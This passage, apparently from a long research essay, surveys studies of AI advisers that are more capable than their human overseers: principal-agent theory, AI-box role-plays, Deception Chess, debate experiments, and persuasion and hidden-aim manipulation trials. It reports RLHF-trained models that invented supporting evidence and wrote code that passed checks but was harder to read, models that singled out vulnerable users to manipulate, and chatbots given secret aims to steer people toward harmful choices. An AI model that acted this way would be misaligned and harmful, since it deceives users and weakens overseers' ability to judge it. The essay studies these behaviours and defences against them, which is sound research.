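so the bonus must be at least $10,000. She then earns $9,000 on average for $3,000 of work, and the other $6,000 is her rent. If the board could monitor her perfectly, it would pay her $3,000 and she would get no rent.

Greater ability can raise or lower the adviser's rent, depending on whether it makes careful work easier or careless work harder to detect. If careful work costs her only $1,000, the bonus falls to about $3,300 and her rent to $2,000, so the board gains from hiring someone better, as Hanson would expect. But if careful work still costs $3,000 and she is skilled at making careless reports look sound, so that they hold up 80% of the time, the bonus has to be $30,000 and her rent rises to $24,000.

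In both cases the board can refuse to hire her once she costs more than the survey is worth, which limits her rent. But this doesn't limit the damage from a bad report that the board believes. The rent is only what the agent gains, and a consultant who earns $10,000 by hiding a flood risk can cost the company $30 million.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the designers of the counterfactual oracle, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. If so, Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions or rivals that can detect and punish betrayal, and Armstrong didn't think people could count on these to restrain powerful AI agents. He pointed out that advisers have deposed child monarchs, and he doubted that the economics literature lists this kind of agency failure. One commenter answered that this counts against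 Hanson only if child monarchs lose their thrones more often than adult ones. Otherwise the example shows that advisers can be dangerous, but not that a wider gap in ability makes them more dangerous.

Another commenter thought Hanson had answered a question about averages, when the worry was that at least one powerful AI would turn dangerous. If each of 100 independent advisers has a 1% chance of betraying its client, the average client is quite safe, but there is a 63% chance that at least one adviser will betray its client. The average is the more useful figure for a single board, but it is doubtful that the advisers would be independent in a society where thousands of boards consult copies of the same model.

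The most thorough reply was Carlier and Davidson's *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), which concluded that the literature provides little evidence either way about these scenarios. Its models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and their results can change with small changes in the assumptions. Rents are also too narrow a measure, because the relationship between principal and agent is only one part of the scenarios. This weakens Hanson's argument without supporting Christiano's, since models that rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals can't show that such agents would be dangerous either. Carlier and Davidson still thought that extended models could be useful, because rents might let AI agents accumulate wealth and influence.

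Researchers have since applied the framework to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies both agency theory and the common law of agency to AI systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply agency theory to a supervising AI that delegates to other AIs. They use the term "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does. Agency loss describes the plant's case better than rent does, because it includes the company's full loss whether or not the AI gains anything.

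### Where the comparison breaks

An estate agent who gets a poor price for every client will run out of referrals, and a financial adviser can lose a licence or be sued. These penalties deter bad advice because human advisers care about money and reputation. Customers can punish an AI's supplier in the same way, but this would put pressure on the supplier, not the AI.

Human advisers also have rivals of about the same ability who can check their work. A second obstetrician can review the first one's recommendation, and a court can call an expert to say whether an adviser's conduct was reasonable. Other AI systems could check an AI adviser in this way if they were capable enough and didn't share its aims. If people had to check it alone, they would be judging work they couldn't have produced.

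Above all, people usually know what a human expert stands to gain. Britain banned fund companies from making performance payments to advisory firms because regulators knew that such payments could bias advice. Schoar still worried that the money would reappear as some other kind of side payment. Regulators might not know a misaligned AI's aims, and so might not know what to ban. Those aims might also overlap far less with its overseers' than an estate agent's do with a seller's, so it might try to steer them more than the modest bias in these studies suggests.

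An AI adviser is easier to test than a human one. Mullainathan and colleagues needed trained actors and 250 appointments, whereas a company could put a hundred thousand invented cases to an AI in a day, changing one detail at a time. But Mullainathan and colleagues knew which funds the advisers earned money by selling, so they knew what to put in the portfolios. Overseers who don't know what an AI is aiming for would have less idea which details to change.

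## Tests of human judgment against a more skilled adviser

Overseers who don't know what an adviser is aiming for could still judge each piece of its advice on its merits. Experimenters can test how well this works by giving people an adviser more skilled than they are, having it argue for good or bad options, and checking what the people decide.

### The AI-box role-plays

In the role-plays mentioned earlier, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. He began them in 2002, after people kept asking him why nobody could keep an AI isolated in a computer. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible* gives the standard reply, that "humans are not secure systems" and that a superintelligence would persuade its keeper to release it. *AI-Box Experiments* describes the challenge he offered to doubters. The gatekeeper could resolve in advance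 to believe anything, as firmly as they liked. The two would talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 if he failed to get out.

Yudkowsky won that game in March 2002 and another, for $20, in July. Soon after the second, he told a mailing list that it had taken about four hours rather than two.

Only the players know how Yudkowsky did it, because they agreed to keep the conversations secret. According to his page on the games, the only rules were secrecy and the two-hour minimum. After the second game, he wrote a fuller protocol, which forbids the AI player from offering real-world inducements such as money.

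The samples are also tiny. *AI-Box Experiment*, a short web page about the games, reports that the AI side won three of five. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, that result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Another player, Tuxedage, lost two games as the AI, one of them with $750 at stake. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one game as the gatekeeper and one as the AI.

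At most, these games show that a persistent person can sometimes talk a volunteer out of a firm commitment in an evening. They can't show how often a more capable adviser would succeed, or whether its arguments would work on someone with more to lose than a small bet. The gatekeepers also knew the AI's exact goal, which a board might not.

### Chess advisers of unknown loyalty

Chess programs judge moves far better than humans do, so researchers can tell whether advice was good even when the player who received it can't. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed using chess to practise dealing with oracles. Before each game, the player would randomly receive either a friendly adviser, which tries to make the player win, or a hostile one, which tries to make the player lose. Both would be far better at chess than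 the player, who would know the odds of getting each but not which one they had. The player could choose a move before seeing the advice, so that researchers could see whether the advice changed it.

The main result would be the probability of a friendly adviser above which listening improves a player's chance of winning. Suppose a player wins 50% of games alone, 90% by obeying a friendly adviser and 10% by obeying a hostile one. Obeying then helps only if the adviser is more than 50% likely to be friendly. A player with some judgment would reject some of the hostile adviser's bad advice, but would also mistakenly reject some of the friendly adviser's good advice. If that changed the win rates to 75% with a friendly adviser and 35% with a hostile one, listening would help whenever the adviser was more than 37.5% likely to be friendly. Miller and colleagues would consider a threshold of 40%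 worse news about powerful oracles than one of 20%.

They expected both advisers to need an understanding of people as well as chess. The hostile adviser has to find moves that look good to a human but turn out badly a few moves later, because an obvious blunder would end its influence. The friendly adviser may have to recommend moves that look strong to the player as well as being strong, because the best move can look bizarre and a hostile adviser could offer the same reassurances.

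Members of LessWrong tried a version of this with human advisers in *Deception Chess*, a series that began in 2023. A weak player faced a computer with help from three stronger players, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. The player knew some of the advisers were lying but not which ones. All four talked in a chat room for a little over two hours.

In the first game, the player was rated very roughly 700 points below the advisers. He won, but afterwards he gave one of the deceivers a 70% chance of being the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, choosing among their suggestions and avoiding anything that looked risky. He found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one.

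The player's caution also led him to reject good advice. When the honest adviser suggested a sound way to simplify a winning position, everyone was suspicious because it involved a sacrifice, and the player chose a different move. The honest adviser later wondered whether he should have held back correct suggestions that looked suspicious.

The deceiver whom the player trusted most had planned to be almost entirely honest and betray the player later, like the patient enemy in Sobel's model. The computer's position collapsed before he could, but he thought he would probably have succeeded if it had held on for another 15 moves. He had also tried to steer the player away from what he thought was the best move by inventing a worry that the queen would get trapped, but later analysis showed that the worry was correct. A far stronger adviser would be unlikely to help the player by mistake like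 this.

In the second game, the player was a near-beginner, the gap in skill was wider, and the player lost. With time running out, one deceiver urged him to take a rook. The honest adviser called this a terrible blunder, but the player took the rook and lost his queen. He said afterwards that he had been sure this deceiver was lying. The advisers could explain only a move or two ahead to him, so they argued from general principles, and the honest one found it harder to show why his advice was better.

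The organiser thought the short time limit and the player's confusion over chess notation made the second game a poorer model of AI advice. One reader replied that overseers facing problems beyond their ability will also be confused and short of time, so the test should include both. Two games were too few to show that the wider gap caused the loss.

### One adviser or two

The honest chess adviser could contradict the deceivers, and researchers have measured how much such contradiction helps. In a consultancy, one adviser argues to a less knowledgeable judge for an answer, and the experimenters choose at random whether that answer is right or wrong, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers.

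*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human advisers who had read a long story and judges who hadn't. The judges answered questions about the story correctly 74% of the time after advice from a single adviser and 84% after a debate between two. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test with language models as advisers. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help and 88% after a debate, and a single adviser helped them less than two did. As the advisers became more persuasive, the judges of debates became more accurate, but judges with a single adviser had more trouble telling when it was misleading them.

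In both experiments, advisers could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. The check stopped them from inventing evidence but not from choosing it selectively. In a debate, the opponent could reply by quoting the sentence the other side had left out.

Debate helps less when the judge lacks skill rather than information. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges and added questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate was clearly better when the advisers could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when both had the same material. A debate might therefore be more reliable for revealing the floods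 than for settling whether three plants with different river water are good evidence about this one.

Debate can also help people who start with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed claims about subjects such as COVID-19. People were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser.

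To ask what happens as the gap widens, researchers need a scale for it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player is rated d points above another, its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance of winning if there are no draws. From games between language models, they estimated that oversight by debate would succeed about 52% of the time against a system 400 points stronger, and less often against stronger systems. That is much better than the 9% a weaker player would manage in an even contest, which suggests either that arguing for the truth helps or that general ability adds less to debating than to other tasks. But it would still leave the overseers failing nearly half the time, and the result comes from models rather than people.

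### Errors that win approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the training rewards the kinds they approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's judgment. People had three to ten minutes to check each answer. They were more likely to approve a model's answers after it was trained this way, but the answers were no more accurate. Their rate of approving wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming tasks.

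Without being asked to, the trained models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the checkers' own tests but were harder to read. Pursuit of approval alone could explain this behavior, so it isn't steering, but it would make a steering adviser harder to catch. The time limit probably mattered, since someone with an hour could have read the whole passage. A director with one evening to read a file of several hundred pages is in much the same position as those checkers.

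In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A company that tested such a model on its most sceptical directors might find nothing wrong.

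### Trust after repeated error

A board will use the same adviser many times, so it might learn to distrust a bad one even if it can't fault any single briefing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, instructed to argue for a particular answer.

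In the first three experiments, the model argued for the right answer in all four opening conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants switched to the model's answer.

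| Participants | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants followed a model that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). They rejected more of the false claims than the true ones in the opening conversations, but their doubts about those claims did not make them more sceptical of the adviser in the next conversation.

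Feedback made participants more careful, but those who were unsure still followed the model 61% of the time after seeing it proved wrong in every earlier conversation, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

Feedback can also help a deceptive adviser that starts out honest. After giving four good answers, a model persuaded 38% of people who were confident and correct to accept a wrong answer if they had received no feedback, and 67% if feedback had confirmed that its earlier answers were good. The directors would probably react similarly if they checked fifty honest briefings and then received a dishonest one about the plant.

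Participants who had received feedback on the consistently wrong model knew it was often wrong but couldn't tell why. They rated mistakes and deliberate instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations, although the model had been instructed to mislead and could have answered correctly. This supports the earlier guess that a board would treat a missing finding as carelessness and keep using the adviser.

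The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and every participant received feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In the final conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap between truth and falsehood was 32 percentage points for humans and 15 for GPT-5, but the experiment couldn't establish that this difference was more than chance. If real, it would fit Khan and colleagues' finding that as a single adviser gets more persuasive, people find it harder to tell when it is arguing for a falsehood.

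Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for the truth gave a model an advantage of only about 1 percentage point when participants were 50% confident in their own answer, but 17 points when they were 90% confident. However, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who said they knew the subject well were not.

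GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, had trouble defending some false claims. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, one doubling earlier. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up 54% of the time. On 11 of the 30 questions, no adviser ever gave up. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, though Jones and colleagues had removed the sourdough question by then. On the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had given up in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended false answers. Overseers therefore can't rely on a more capable model to abandon a bad argument when they challenge it.

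These experiments probably overstate somewhat how easily a board would be misled. Participants earned nothing for a right answer, most were students, and conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes. A director with millions at stake would presumably take longer. But the advisers used crude methods. They made false statements in nearly all the conversations where they had a false answer to defend, and they misled people without saying anything false in only 1.4% of all conversations. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about selective advice, which is harder to check.

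### An honest rival isn't always enough

The theory of competing advisers suggests that a board should want a second adviser, but an honest adviser may lose the competition. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) ran seven experiments in which 802 participants bet on whether a lottery would come up black or white. In each of 20 rounds, the participant hired one of two computer-controlled advisers, placed the bet it recommended, saw what the other would have recommended and then learned the result.

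Both advisers saw the same evidence about the odds. One always reported it truthfully. The other was truthful when hired, but when the participant had ignored its advice and the evidence was weak, it confidently recommended the colour the evidence did not favour. This strategic adviser was never more accurate than the honest one, yet participants increasingly hired it over the rounds. The trend was clear in six of the seven experiments and too weak to rule out chance in the other. It also appeared in groups of five who voted and in pairs who discussed the choice.

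The strategy comes from a model in which the client multiplies each adviser's influence by the square of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, then rescales the two influences to sum to 1. Suppose the honest adviser has influence 0.6 and the strategic one 0.4, and black has a 55% chance. If both say 55%, they gain or lose equally and the client keeps the honest adviser. If the strategic adviser instead gives white an 80% chance and white comes up, its influence rises to

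(0.4 × 0.8²) / (0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.45²) ≈ 0.68,

and the client switches. The lie therefore gives it a 45% chance of being hired next, while the truth gives it none. Real participants behaved in roughly this way, and were most likely to switch after they lost a bet that the ignored adviser had opposed.

Participants received feedback every round, but each result was only weak evidence of how good the advice was. If one adviser is right 55% of the time and the other always contradicts it, the worse adviser still has a 41% chance of doing at least as well over 20 rounds. A board that judges advice by whether plants flood learns even more slowly.

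The participants lost nothing by hiring the strategic adviser, because it told the truth once hired. But an adviser could use the same method to displace an honest rival and then give bad advice. A board could guard against this by comparing the advisers' evidence as well as their results. The participants couldn't compare evidence because they saw only recommendations, whereas the judges in the debates could read each side's quotations and replies.

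### Consulting a personal AI

A director who doubts the company's adviser can ask an AI assistant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models what an adviser would do if it could predict the assistant's answer but didn't know whether anyone would ask for it.

In one model, people average their own first estimate with the advice they receive, weighting each by how much they trust it. Suppose a company's directors initially want to spend $40 million on a plant, their personal AI will also recommend $40 million, and the company's adviser wants them to spend $60 million. The directors give equal weight to each figure they have. If they never consult the personal AI, the adviser can recommend $80 million, since the average of 40 and 80 is 60. If they always consult it, the adviser can recommend $100 million, since the average of 40, 40 and 100 is also 60. A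 second opinion therefore doesn't protect the directors if they always use it and the adviser can predict it.

The adviser does worse when it can't tell whether the directors will consult the personal AI. If the chance is 50%, its best recommendation is about $86 million. The directors then spend about $63 million without a consultation and $55 million with one, so the adviser misses its target either way. With these weights, its expected loss (the average squared miss) is greatest when the chance of a consultation is 60%. The adviser also does worse when it can't fully predict the personal AI's recommendation, because it can offset only the part it predicts.

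The directors in this model never ask why the adviser's figure is so high. Real directors might, and an adviser that had to defend $100 million to a sceptical board would have less freedom to exaggerate. The model also covers only numerical advice, so it doesn't show whether a second AI would notice that a briefing had left out the floods.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants and scripted recommendations. When advice from a company AI and a personal AI appeared together, participants gave about 37% of the weight in their final forecasts to the company AI, 28% to the personal AI and 35% to their own first estimates. No adviser in the game tried to mislead participants, so the results show that people use a second opinion, but not that it protects them from misleading advice.

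The experiment also shows how easily people go without a second opinion. In some rounds, participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's recommendation. When the code had four characters and they had ten seconds to type it, they obtained the recommendation in 51% of rounds. When it had ten characters and they had eight seconds, they tried in 42% of rounds but succeeded in only 20%. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the recommendation in ten opportunities. A board could remove this obstacle by including a second briefing in every director's pack, but based on the model, that briefing should probably come from a system whose answers the first adviser can't predict.

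## How far AI persuasion and advice change what people do

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to judge which answer or move was right. Directors voting on a plant must also decide what they want and how much risk they will accept, and most already lean one way. An adviser steers them only if it changes what they do. Researchers have tested whether AI can do this, using systems instructed to persuade, ordinary chatbots, and chatbots that hid an aim from the user.

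### AI against champions and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of ordinary people, experts, and AI systems instructed to persuade. They ran four preregistered experiments (they fixed their plans before collecting data) with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people recruited online.

In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured persuasion by how much further ratings moved than they did after a chat with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to persuade by supplying information.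 They beat all four groups of people:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online participants (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions and chose the policies themselves. They spent about eight paid hours on research, competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned more the closer they came to the AI's performance. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, and no individual estimate was above the AI's average.

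A vote can magnify a lead as small as 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. Suppose nine directors all oppose the plant at first, and each has a 48% chance of switching, independently of the others. The board then approves the plant 45% of the time. If each director's chance is 30%, the board approves it only 10% of the time. Real directors would influence one another and are probably harder to persuade than people paid to discuss policy, so these figures only illustrate how a difference in individual persuasion can grow in a group vote.

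### Why the lead vanished at human speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words at a time and waited about 92 seconds before sending them. With these limits, the AI's lead over the debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

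Before this experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the coaching added only about 1 point to their persuasiveness, which could be chance. They remained 4.1 points behind the unrestricted AI. Even the slowed AI was as persuasive as these champion debaters, who had trained specifically to beat it.

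Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI persuades mainly by making many claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims in each conversation, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they learned less from it, but their ratings of enjoyment fell only about half as much.

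This evidence is strong but indirect, because nobody assigned the number of claims at random, and the restriction changed length and speed together. It also doesn't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular listener. Participants might also have taken a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would mean an adviser could sway a board with thirty weak points.

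Claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to a feeling of having learned a lot. A board would therefore be unwise to rely on its directors to notice false statements as they read, even though a fact-checker with the file could catch them.

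A board can limit the length of an adviser's writing much more easily than a social network can. In a typical conversation the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words and the slowed one about 350. A two-page briefing of perhaps 1,000 words is between the two. A tighter limit would leave the adviser less room to argue, as with the low-bandwidth oracle, and would protect directors from being overwhelmed with claims. But it would also make them depend more on the adviser's choice of which claims to include, and give the adviser a better excuse for leaving out the floods.

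Much of the effect also faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated them once more, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. (The follow-up was not part of the original plan.)

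Directors who read a briefing at night and vote the next morning wouldn't be helped by its persuasive effect fading over time. Fading might help on a project with many stages, if they reconsider the plant six months later, when the effect has weakened. But the adviser would probably write the briefing for that meeting too, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

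### Persuading people to give up money

People can change their opinion about a policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment involved money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

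Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p. The AI persuaded more people to give something and got larger gifts from those who gave. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on giving.

This partly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. The human persuaders were professionals raising money for a cause they knew well, and the participants gave up real money. The comparison with a neutral chat addresses part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to an earlier donation test, because it subtracts what people would have given anyway.

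But giving 21p more to help children is hardly harmful. The donor may be glad to have done it and would barely notice the loss. Someone who gives away pennies after a pleasant chat might still refuse to risk their savings.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion that was sometimes clearly against the listener's interest. They paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two options per question. While answering, most participants chatted with a partner, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them.

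When the partner argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it 46% of the time if the partner was Claude and 35% if it was a person. Some participants would have been wrong anyway, so comparing their accuracy with that of people working alone is a better measure of the harm. People working alone got 70% of the questions right, compared with 62% when a person was misleading them and 55% when Claude was. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 reduced accuracy from 75% to 58%.

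Each team tested half of the prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues used trained persuaders but had them ask for something harmless. Liu and colleagues had persuaders argue for answers that cost the listener money, but the human persuaders were ordinary online participants. Together, the results make the prediction look doubtful for short text conversations with little at stake, but they don't settle whether an AI would outdo a skilled fraudster or lobbyist when the listener could lose a lot.

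Quiz participants became less willing to accept Claude's wrong answers as the quiz went on. This was the main reason Claude's lead over human persuaders, about 13 points on the first question, shrank by about 1 point with each further question. After staying at least 80% sure of a right answer that Claude argued against, participants followed its later advice about 61% of the time instead of 73%. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback did not become more sceptical of an adviser that was always wrong. The quiz participants may have become more sceptical because they knew some of the answers well enough to notice when Claude was wrong.

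Liu and colleagues linked Claude's advantage to its use of words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders used fewer such words than people did, and that controlling for them didn't reduce the AI's advantage. If that holds for newer models in general, telling an AI adviser to sound less certain would do little to limit its influence.

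### Advice from an AI with nothing to sell

The AI systems in these experiments argued for a conclusion because they had been told to. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues tested an ordinary adviser instead. Some of its 572 participants acted as advisers, and the rest decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity if they won it. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

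An AI with the same proportional effect as the one that raised money for Save the Children would have increased the average gift by about £20. With this many participants, Maier and colleagues would almost certainly have detected an increase of that size.

The researchers instructed the model to discuss the decision and stay on topic, without favouring either the charity or the participant. When they asked it directly how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. It seems to have adapted to what each participant already wanted to do, and it affirmed their plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. So a preference that researchers find by questioning a model in isolation may not show up in its advice.

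The two donation experiments also differed in their stakes, though it's hard to say which were higher. Maier and colleagues' participants had only a chance of winning £97, while Hackenburg and colleagues' participants already had their £1.

An adviser that made generous people give less and mean people give more could change many decisions without changing the average, so it also matters which outcome a study measures. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) looked for changes of this kind. Its 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to share with a stranger and whether to support a policy. Most of the decisions affected their pay. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then either chose alone or talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) before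 choosing.

The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would grow. Participants also made slightly smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the chatbot still raising points on the other side that people had neglected.

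For a third group of decisions, the chatbot was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77%, and the gap between the two sides was about the same as without any advice. The extra instruction also made the chatbot more flattering, but its choice of considerations predicted its effect on decisions better than flattery or agreement did.

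This is some of the best evidence that selective advice can affect decisions, and it suggests that such advice might work most easily on people who already lean the way the adviser wants. The more one-sided chatbot failed to pull people back, but it didn't push them further than they would have gone alone. If the directors already lean toward approving the plant, the AI may only need to leave out the floods, which an ordinary chatbot might have mentioned even while flattering them. A board that leans toward rejection would be harder to move.

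### Chatbots with a hidden aim

A misaligned adviser would look like an ordinary assistant while favouring an outcome of its own. Ordinary chatbots have no hidden aim, and participants in the persuasion experiments could usually see what their partner was arguing for. Researchers have imitated a misaligned adviser by giving chatbots secret instructions.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to consider imaginary decisions. Some were about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might have a low initial price but subscription fees that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget. Participants read and rated all four options, discussed them with GPT-4o for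 at least ten turns and then rated them again.

One group of participants talked to a neutral assistant. A second group's assistant had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and a third group's had the same instructions plus a list of established psychological tactics. All the assistants received the participant's personality traits from a questionnaire.

People switched to a harmful option in 61% of financial decisions when the assistant had a secret aim, 60% when it also had the list of tactics, and 28% when it was neutral. (The paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral assistant.) In emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% for both assistants with a secret aim and 13% for the neutral one.

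Few participants mentioned that anything was wrong. Sabour and colleagues asked them for general comments but didn't ask directly about ulterior motives. For the financial decisions, 13% of those whose assistant had only the secret aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. For the emotional decisions, the figures were 8% and 10%. Others may have noticed and said nothing, but at least three quarters of participants in every group described the assistant as helpful.

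The list of tactics did not make the assistant more effective at changing choices and may have made it easier to notice, but each group had only about 40 people, so the difference could be chance. If this result holds, a steering adviser would be hard to identify by its style, because it could steer people just as well with plain, friendly advice.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports a similar result from 1,035 conversations in which people sought everyday advice from language models with hidden incentives. Models can learn to detect manipulative tactics in such conversations, but the tactics they detected did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. A company that monitored its AI adviser for flattery and false urgency could therefore miss the conversations that changed people's beliefs the most. When researchers asked language models to predict the belief changes directly,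 the predictions correlated moderately with the actual changes (about 0.3 to 0.5).

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether warnings help. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen, such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim related to that topic, such as nudging the person toward risky financial decisions. From the chatbot's third reply onward, about half the participants also saw warnings on manipulative messages. They could open a warning to read which tactic the chatbot was using and what it was trying to achieve.

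People moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was promoting when they received no warnings, compared with 3.3 points when they did. The first figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers offered people topics they had initially rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise on a second rating. That would affect both groups equally, so the 12-point benefit of the warnings is more reliable. Both groups also became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, whether or not they had resisted the chatbot.

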